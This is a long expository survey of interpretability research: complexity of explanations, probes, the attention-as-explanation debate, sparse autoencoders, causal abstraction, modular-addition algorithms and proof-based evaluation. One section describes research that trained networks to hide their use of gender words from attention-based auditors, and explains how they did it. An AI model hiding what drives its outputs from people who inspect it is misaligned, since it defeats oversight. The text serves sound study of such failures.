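Networks are harder to analyse because they can compute any logical formula. The unit ReLU(1 − x) computes "not", and a unit like those in the ten-pair network computes "and", so these units can be combined into a network that returns 1 exactly when a given formula is true. Checking whether the network ever returns 1 then requires checking whether the formula can be true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. The units that make the ten-pair network so compact therefore also make networks in general hard to analyse.

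Some questions are hard to answer even for decision trees. The procedure of Izza and colleagues quickly finds a reason that would no longer be sufficient if any input were dropped, but a different set of inputs may give a shorter one. Finding the shortest reason is NP-complete. That task is easier for linear models, but counting is harder for them, so neither kind of model is easier on every question.

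*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to how far a case could change without changing the output, as when a bank tells an applicant that it would have refused the loan even if the applicant had earned more. This is also easier to compute for trees and linear models than for networks. But *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that trees can lose their advantage when explanations have to ignore unrealistic inputs, such as a newborn with a driving licence. If a neural network determines which inputs are realistic, questions like the first three in the table can become as hard to answer for a tree as for a network.

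Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. Complexity measures how much work a computer must do to find an answer, and a person may learn little from that answer even when it is correct. The results also concern the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to analyse. For example, when the ten-pair network outputs 1, the fewest inputs that must change to make it output 0 is the number of pairs with both inputs on. When it outputs 0, changing one input is enough to make it output 1 if any input is on, and two must change if none is.

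"Polynomial time" is also relative to the size of the model. With 100 pairs instead of ten, the network has 101 units, but a tree needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, or about 10³⁰. A polynomial-time algorithm doesn't help if the tree is too large for any computer to store. But when an accurate tree is small enough to build, a program can quickly give exact answers to three of the four questions in the table. No known method is guaranteed to do this for every network of similar size.

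## Does a quantity one can read show what produced the output?

The path through a decision tree records exactly what the program did, but it can include tests that made no difference to the output. Neural networks raise a similar problem. Some of the numbers inside them, such as the weight a language model gives to each word of a sentence, seem to show why the network produced an output. Researchers disagree about when such a number counts as a reason for the output.

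### Present, readable and used

Researchers often look for information inside a network by training a probe to predict some property from the activations. If a probe can predict from a language model's activations whether a sentence is in the past tense, the activations contain information about tense. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that only observe a network from methods that change it to study the effects. A probe only observes. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe therefore shows that information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it.

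In the exclusive-or network, a probe may be unable to read information that is present, and the network may not use information that a probe can read. The two inputs together determine the correct answer, but a linear probe cannot read it from them because no linear model computes exclusive-or. A linear probe can read the answer from the hidden layer, as h1 − 2·h2.

Now suppose we add a third hidden unit, h3 = ReLU(x1), with an outgoing weight of 0. A probe can then recover x1 from the hidden layer for all four inputs. Without h3, even the best probe would be right for only three of them, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same values of h1 and h2. But the output is still h1 − 2·h2, and changing h3 doesn't affect it.

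Leakage in concept bottlenecks is the opposite case, in which a network uses information that its labels do not cover. In both cases, researchers have to change the internal value, for example with interchange interventions, to find out what the network uses.

### Why people read attention as explanation

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a network for translation, and it soon spread to other tasks. A simple text classifier with attention turns each word t into a list of numbers, or vector, hₜ, and gives it a weight αₜ. The weights add up to 1, and the classifier computes its output from the weighted sum

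α1·h1 + α2·h2 + … + αₙ·hₙ.

Colouring each word by its attention weight produces a heat map that seems to show what the network based its decision on. From 2015 on, researchers used attention this way to explain image captions, medical predictions and much else. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a 2016 paper's description of attention as "an important way to explain the workings of neural models".

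Attention weights may not show which words produced the output. Suppose a film review consists of the words "superb" and "excellent", and both have the vector (2, 1). With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.9·(2, 1) + 0.1·(2, 1) = (2, 1). With weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it is also (2, 1). Any weights that add up to 1 give the same output, so a heat map that highlights "superb" is no evidence that "superb" mattered more than "excellent".

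Different weights on the words can produce the same output. A classifier with two categories needs only one number from the weighted sum, so each word in effect has a single score. If three words have scores of 3, 1 and −1, putting all the weight on the second word gives 1. Splitting the weight equally between the first and third words also gives 1, although a heat map of those weights would highlight entirely different words.

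### Different attention, same output

Jain and Wallace tested whether this happens in trained networks. They mainly studied recurrent networks that process a text in both directions and carry information from word to word, so the vector for one word can contain information about any other. The tasks included classifying film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions about news articles.

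Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as the gradient of the output with respect to the word, or how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 on long film reviews and 0.13 or less on messages about hockey or baseball. When they replaced the recurrent part of the model with one that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

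"Attention is not Explanation" argues that different attention weights should produce a different prediction. Its test kept the word vectors fixed and searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to 0.69.

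In one negative film review, the original attention weights highlighted "waste", while the alternative weights highlighted "was". The network gave the review a score of 0.01 in both cases, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the score by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be mainly responsible for the prediction.

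Attention was a better guide to what produced the output when the task was to identify patients with diabetes, where a few words in the notes are enough to determine the answer. Moving attention away from those words changed the output. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are not a definitive measure of importance, and that the network's attention mechanism might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

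### Removing the words with the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weaker claim that attention shows which vectors matter to the layers after it, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. They set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the network's decision changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

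Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. When it had less effect, the two items' weights tended to be nearly equal. But in the great majority of cases, removing the highest-weighted item did not change the decision.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed, and compared this order with one based on gradients. In ten of the 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals on more than half the texts. In some networks, the decision did not change until most of the items were gone. In networks that did not mix information, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

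The failure to change a decision is weaker evidence than it may seem. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it. Removing one sentence then has no effect even if the network used it, just as backup heads in GPT-2 small can compensate for removed heads. The comparison with gradients is stronger evidence because the same redundancy affects both removal orders.

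### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the finding that attention often disagrees with other measures of importance, but they object to the search for alternative attention weights. A trained network computes these weights with parameters that it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text without using those parameters, so they did not show that any trained network would produce them. The search's success is unsurprising because it could vary the weights on 179 words in an average long film review and had to preserve only one number.

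Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that the conclusion depends on what "explanation" means. An explanation is plausible if it gives people a sensible account of the decision, and faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. A second heat map is more of a problem for someone who claims that attention is faithful, since it does not make the first heat map implausible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter propose several tests that people can run on their own networks. The simplest is to give every word the same weight. On two sets of news texts this barely lowered performance, so the learned attention weights could not have contributed much there. Another test is to train the same network from several random starting points and see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes it varied a good deal, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative attention patterns less remarkable.

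In their main test, they trained a complete second network, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the first with attention that is as different as possible. They also trained a simple network that processes each word separately and had to use attention weights taken from one of the other two. If the adversary's attention is as good an explanation as the original, the simple network should perform equally well with either. The table gives the results for one setting of the adversary. Performance is the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

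| Task | Original network | Adversary | Difference in attention (maximum 0.69) | Simple network with original attention | Simple network with adversary's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

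The first two columns of scores support Jain and Wallace. On long film reviews, a properly trained network with almost entirely different attention performed as well as the original. The adversary lost much performance only on diabetes, and a milder version with a difference of 0.409 lost none.

The last two columns support Wiegreffe and Pinter. On three of the four tasks, the original attention was a much better guide than the adversary's, so it was not arbitrary. This shows that ordinary attention tends to pick out words that are informative about the task, but not that the original network based its decision on them, since a person who had never seen the network could also highlight useful words in a film review.

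Both results may hold because the recurrent part of the network can move information between words. If the adversary has moved the information in "waste" to the vector for "was", a high weight on "was" correctly shows which vector the classifier used. It misleads only a reader who assumes that the vector represents just the word "was". The simple network cannot move information between words, so the same weight is useless there.

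Later papers qualify the evidence from adversaries. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) notes that very different attention could be a second sensible explanation or a perverse one, and researchers cannot tell which unless they already know the plausible explanations. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of training did not produce different attention for question answering or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The adversaries may therefore be specific to simple classification.

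### Attention that hides what a network uses

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained networks to perform a task well while keeping attention away from certain words, so that the networks' attention would mislead an auditor.

One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues selected the biographies so that gender was a useful clue. A recurrent network trained in the usual way put 50.3% of its attention on words such as "she" and "Mr", and was right 96.4% of the time. After the special training, the network put less than 0.01% of its attention on these words, but was still right 96.7% of the time. A network that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the retrained network was almost certainly still using them.

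The evidence is even clearer in a task where pronouns determined the correct answer. A recurrent network was right 63.3% of the time without the pronouns, but every time when they were present and received practically no attention.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways this happened. Recurrent networks copied information from the pronouns to neighbouring words, so setting the attention on pronouns to zero after training still left more than 99% of the answers correct. A network that could not move information between words instead made the pronouns' vectors larger. A word contributes its attention weight multiplied by its vector, so a weight of 0.01 on a value of 300 adds as much as a weight of 1 on a value of 3.

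They then showed heat maps for the surgeon task to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention, and none when they saw the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated heat maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). Three people are too few to estimate how often auditors would be fooled, but the measurements of the networks do not depend on the students' judgments.

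These results show that a reader cannot tell from a heat map alone whether to trust it. Pruthi and colleagues note that any insight it gives would depend on knowing the network's training objective. The results do not show that ordinary attention is deceptive, because nobody had trained the networks in the earlier studies to hide anything.

Both sides of the dispute now have good reason to reject an attention heat map as sufficient evidence of what produced an output. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the adversarial models should make anyone looking for a single faithful interpretation cautious. Attention can still help researchers decide where to look, especially in networks that keep the words separate.

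It is less clear how often attention misleads people in models that nobody has manipulated. Of these four studies, only the one by Pruthi and colleagues included a transformer, which can mix information between tokens at every layer. Causal tests, like those Wang and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small, are a safer guide to what produced an output.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

The same dispute has arisen over a newer method. Many units in a language model are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things, a property that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call polysemanticity. A popular hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction, called a feature, in the space of activations. Since few concepts are relevant to any one piece of text, only a few features should be active at a time.

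A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to find these directions. It takes a list of activations x from the model and computes

z = ReLU(E·x + b),

x̂ = D·z + c.

The encoder E determines how active each feature is, and each column of the decoder D is the direction of one feature. Training must bring x̂ close to x with only a few features active. This is the sparse coding problem that Gregor and LeCun worked on, except that the dictionary D is also learned. A typical autoencoder for a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, while the layer has 2,304 activations.

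Supporters of the method can point to features that people can name and use. Early work on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal language. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

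The researchers changed the feature and saw an effect that fitted its label, which goes further than a heat map or a probe. But such a large change puts the model in a state it would not normally reach. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model uses this feature as a unit when it answers ordinary questions about San Francisco.

### Autoencoders for random networks

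In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights, which had learned nothing.

They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder with an automated test like Bai and Ma's, which measured how well a language model's descriptions of the features predicted when each feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features of random networks scored about as well as features of trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control experiment that replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared.

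A network with random weights can have features with accurate descriptions because its input text already has structure. A word appears in some places and not in others, and multiplying its vector by random weights usually preserves this difference. The description "the word 'river'" may therefore fit a feature's activations perfectly, even though the network has not learned to do anything with that information.

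Heap and colleagues found a difference that was not reflected in the scores. Features of random networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore accept that autoencoders may find something of interest in trained models, but argue that a high average score is not enough to show that they have.

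### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. It first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features (one of these designs found three). The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest feature activations, found 99.9% of the features.

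When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% of the features and the other designs found 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well using features other than the ones that produced them.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with ones whose training was restricted. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move, but the cosine similarity between each direction and its starting value had to stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

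The second version came close to full training. In the settings reported, it reproduced 79% of the variation, compared with 85% for full training. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90, and it scored 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72. But these directions were not really random, so the result is less damaging than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned component of 0.6 at right angles to that value, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that component can point in a great many directions.

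The version with completely random directions did worse on some tests, reproducing only 58% of the variation and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing. But when Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single feature that best identified a concept, such as the topic of a news story, the random version did as well as the fully trained one, with an accuracy of 0.70. Among 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance.

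The editing test changes the model's internals, so it seems to test whether the model uses the features being edited. Researchers replace some of the features active for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". They choose which features to replace by training a mask on examples. The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

With so many features, the mask can combine directions that mean little individually into a change that has the desired effect. A successful edit therefore shows that the activations contain information about the country and that later layers use it. It doesn't show that the model divides this information into the autoencoder's features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of the method itself.

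### Autoencoders with different starting points

If autoencoders discovered a model's own features, two trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same feature in the other autoencoder.

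Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features on a small Pythia model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had good descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to people may still depend on the seed.

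The result also depends on the design of the autoencoder. Older designs that use ReLU and penalize the sum of activations agreed more across seeds than TopK designs did, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders found more than 90% of features in common. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training results were robust across two seeds, but similar overall results alone do not show that individual features match.

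Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features a model truly uses. This does not affect Belrose's argument for calling networks white boxes, which does not require a unique set of parts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one autoencoder reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. Most features reappeared in either nearly every autoencoder or almost none, and the second group was smaller. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures partly because these autoencoders had only 16,384 features and a match required similar decoder directions but not similar encoder directions.

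Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the autoencoder's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Removing stable features worsened its predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio to compensate for unstable features being active less often.

The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features but only 11.3% of those for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases, grammar or meaning. By collecting stable features from several autoencoders, Gerasimov and colleagues could build a new autoencoder that depended less on the seed and rebuilt the activations about as well.

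This answers part of the objection, since the features that depend most on the seed contribute least to the model's predictions. But a feature can also be stable because the text has a regular structure, which even a random network can preserve. The removal experiment is better evidence than stability that the model uses the features. It shows that GPT-2's predictions depend on what the stable features contain as a group, but not that any one feature's description is correct.

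Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same part of the activation space in every autoencoder, so they were not just noise. If an auditor names one of these features as the reason for an output, another auditor who trains an autoencoder from a different seed will probably not find it.

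## Can a network be called explained when several explanations pass?

Causal tests can reject an account of a network, but more than one account may pass them. For the exclusive-or network, y = h1 − 2·h2, the result depends on how precisely researchers read the output. When they used the exact output, Hypothesis A ("at least one input is on, and not both") failed six of the 16 swaps of h1, while Hypothesis B (the count minus twice the carry) passed them all.

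Tests of language models often check only which answer the model prefers. The equivalent here is to read any output above 0.5 as 1 and anything else as 0. Every swap produces one of six combinations of h1 and h2:

| h1 | h2 | Exact output | Output read as 0 or 1 | Hypothesis A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
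| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hypothesis A now agrees with the network in all 16 swaps of h1 and all 16 swaps of h2. So does Hypothesis B, whose formula gives the exact output. Swapping both units at once, using values from two different inputs, cannot distinguish the hypotheses either, because it produces no new combinations of h1 and h2.

### Counting the explanations that pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass the tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters, and the paper uses the same word for an explanation that is the only one to pass.

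They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then searched for explanations of it in two ways. First, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits gave all the right answers. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Second, they took two algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables perfectly under interchange interventions. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

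Hypothesis B could not appear in either search, because its count has three values and Méloux and colleagues considered only two-valued variables. The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

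These totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but a network with backup mechanisms, like GPT-2 small, may contain an algorithm in more than one place. Running a circuit alone is also a lenient test, because it doesn't show what its units do when the rest of the network is present. Two different algorithms also both passed interchange interventions in a network with only six hidden units, and this finding is harder to dismiss.

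### Maps that do the work themselves

When a variable does not have its own units, researchers translate the activations into new coordinates, swap the variable's value there, and translate back. This map must be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction does not limit how complicated it can be.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, some map will perfectly match any algorithm to any network, provided that five conditions hold:

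- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the correct answers on the task.

The original exclusive-or network fails the second condition because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. As a result, some false explanations of it can be ruled out. Under Hypothesis C, for example, the network stores x1 and then compares it with x2. Swapping in the stored value from (1, 0) should then have a different effect from swapping in the one from (0, 1), but no map can produce this difference because the hidden layer is the same for both inputs.

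The protection disappears if we add the unused unit from the example about probes, h3 = ReLU(x1). The hidden layer can then have these coordinates:

a = h3

b = h1 − h3

c = h2 − a·b

On the four binary inputs, a equals x1, b equals x2 and c is always 0. The reverse translation is h3 = a, h1 = a + b and h2 = c + a·b. Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Replacing a with its value from the source gives a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. Translating back gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the network returns 0. Hypothesis C predicts this output because the stored value and x2 are now equal. It predicts the exact output in all 16 swaps.

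Yet h3 has no effect on the output, and the other two units do not record which input was on. Hypothesis C passes because the reverse translation multiplies a by b to get the correct h2 for the new pair of values. The general theorem relies on the same freedom in defining the map. If the activations identify the input, a complex enough map can recover the input, carry out the algorithm, and set the activations to values that produce the algorithm's answer.

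The fifth condition excludes untrained networks, but Sutter and colleagues found experimentally that complex maps can succeed on them too. They used the indirect-object task from the study of GPT-2 small and a one-variable algorithm that records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Trained maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out sentences for Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect agreement throughout training.

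Such a map can be hard to find, even when the theorem guarantees that it exists. On the task with two pairs of shapes, Sutter and colleagues' maps stayed near 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first shape. Even for the successful maps, agreement was low when the test sentences contained names that were not in the map's training data.

### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers had encountered this problem with physical objects. By a simple definition, an object runs a program if someone can match its successive states to the program's. Suppose a rock warms through four temperatures while a program goes through the states A, B, A and B. If we label the first and third temperatures A and the others B, the rock has run the program. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, by such a definition, every ordinary object runs every program of this kind. John Searle argued in 1992 that, by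 the same definition, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these mappings cover only what actually happened. A computer running the program would also have gone through the right states if it had started differently, and nothing about the rock guarantees this. Chalmers also divided a program's state into components and required the object to have a separate part for each, with the parts affecting one another in the same way as the components do.

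Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard Sutter and colleagues' theorem as a stronger version of the older argument, because with an unrestricted map any algorithm can pass even interchange interventions, which test what would have happened under other conditions. Requiring separate parts would rule out Hypothesis C, which fails for every choice of actual units. But it would also exclude good explanations. In a network trained on the pairs of shapes, no groups of units matched the expected algorithm, yet rotating the activations revealed it.

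Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable map exists, since the map gives people perfect control over the behaviour it covers. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in untested cases or after further training. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to manage with pairs of arrows too.

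The maps that failed on new names do not meet this demand. Ordinary held-out data is too weak to test this, because maps for random networks passed when the names were familiar. Geiger and colleagues cite more encouraging evidence from experiments with linear maps, where the variables researchers found helped predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two others, and a variant gave the prices in Turkish lira.

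### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only linear maps, often just rotations. This rules out Hypothesis C. The exclusive-or network has a linear output layer, so if the map is also linear, the output after a swap is the sum of a number that depends only on the base and a number that depends only on the source. Under Hypothesis C, this output should be the exclusive-or of the source's x1 and the base's x2, but no such sum can compute exclusive-or, even if outputs are read only as above or below 0.5.

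In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the success of linear maps followed the language model's own performance more closely than the success of complex maps did. But linear maps miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, as some small recurrent networks do. Restricting the test to linear maps could therefore hide the real mechanism, while allowing nonlinear ones could make the test meaningless. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no general solution. The dilemma may matter less for large language models, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained one shown to store a causal variable nonlinearly.

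Linear maps can also give false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary language model that has a unit for the gender of a sentence's subject, but no connections leading out of that unit. Let g be the unit's activation, −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. Suppose that the model chooses a plural verb when another activation, n, is above 0, and that n is −0.5 for all singular subjects.

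Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates proportional to g + n and g − n. These are −1.5 and −0.5 for a singular masculine subject, and 0.5 and 1.5 for a singular feminine subject. Replacing the masculine subject's first coordinate with the feminine subject's gives 0.5 and −0.5. These convert back to g = 0 and n = 0.5, so the model now produces a plural verb. Gender therefore seems to control the verb, although the model never uses g.

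Sutter and colleagues found similar "parasite features" in real language models. In Pythia-1b, a linear map made the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. That explanation is implausible, but the same thing seems to have happened with a plausible one. Researchers had suggested that Llama 3.1-8B uses a variable for carrying a one when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, replacing this variable in 27 + 64 = 91 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, should change the answer to 81.

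The researchers could not find the carry variable using rotations, but they could using slightly more flexible linear maps. Deleting the two dimensions they found lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this does not prove that the dimensions were unused. But with similar maps, the researchers could also make the carry signal change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do. Allowing only linear maps therefore removes some false explanations, but researchers still need to check whether the network depends on what they find with those maps.

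Madsen and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues to support building the variables into a network during training, so that nobody has to search for a map afterwards.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition has given researchers a real case of competing explanations. It works like adding hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer did such sums. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the algorithm, which researchers now call the Clock. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and then turns back by the angle for each possible answer. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for an answer c to the sum a + b is proportional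 to

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is correct.

Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that other networks trained on the same task use a different algorithm. The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers, on a straight line across the circle. The point between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling that angle again gives 2. But the halfway point moves towards the centre as the numbers get further apart, so the score becomes

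|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The numbers 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so the point halfway between them is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. Networks can compensate by using several circles on which the numbers appear in different orders.

Both algorithms give the right answers, but researchers can tell them apart because only the Pizza's scores depend on the difference between a and b. Small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it sharply from one algorithm to the other. A correct explanation of one network may therefore be false of another that behaves the same way and has almost the same design.

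One network can also contain several mechanisms at once. Zhong and colleagues often found multiple imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. Before cleanup, a network can contain both memorised answers and the new circuit, so an account that mentions only one would be incomplete.

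*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. That algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a group of units responds most strongly to numbers about 3.93 apart, and so narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number. Groups with other spacings narrow it further. Clock networks do the same, so this account covers both kinds of network but leaves out the arithmetic that distinguishes them.

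### Choosing the shortest explanation

Researchers could choose the shortest explanation that passes. This would count against Hypothesis C if the length included the map, since A and B don't need the formulas for a, b and c. Geiger and colleagues give a reason to expect short explanations to predict better. Both people and networks seem to favour compact solutions when they have to generalise, so a short algorithm is more likely to be the one a network learned.

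Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity will settle most cases. In their experiments it did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether one extra unit is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. An explanation's length also depends on the language it is written in. Hypothesis A is short in a language with words for "and" and "not", while Hypothesis B is short in the language of arithmetic. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers never resolved a similar debate about how complex a probe should be, though they proposed several ways to measure complexity.

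### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much it helps people prove about a network. They write a program that reads the weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. Testing every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. With a good explanation, the program can skip most of this work and still guarantee an accuracy almost as high.

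The network for ten pairs of inputs, for example, has 2²⁰ possible input combinations, or about a million. Someone who knows that each hidden unit handles one pair can test each unit on the four states of its pair, then test the last unit on each total from 0 to 10. These 51 checks prove that the network is right on every combination.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that receives the most attention. The researchers turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths. The table gives average results.

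| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9 |
| Treat the network's three paths separately | about 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Also use the account of attention and copying | about 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| The same, with cruder estimates of some sums | about 2²¹ | 34.9 |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The proofs assume the most harmful values for the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. An explanation therefore cannot score well through a lucky choice of ablation, as a circuit can when researchers replace the other heads' outputs with averages. Proofs of equal length gave better guarantees for transformers that fitted the explanation more closely.

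This caution also limits the method. Even if the unexplained part of each matrix is tiny, their worst possible combination can produce an error orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. The method may then guarantee almost nothing, even though the explanation is nearly right. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a serious problem in larger networks.

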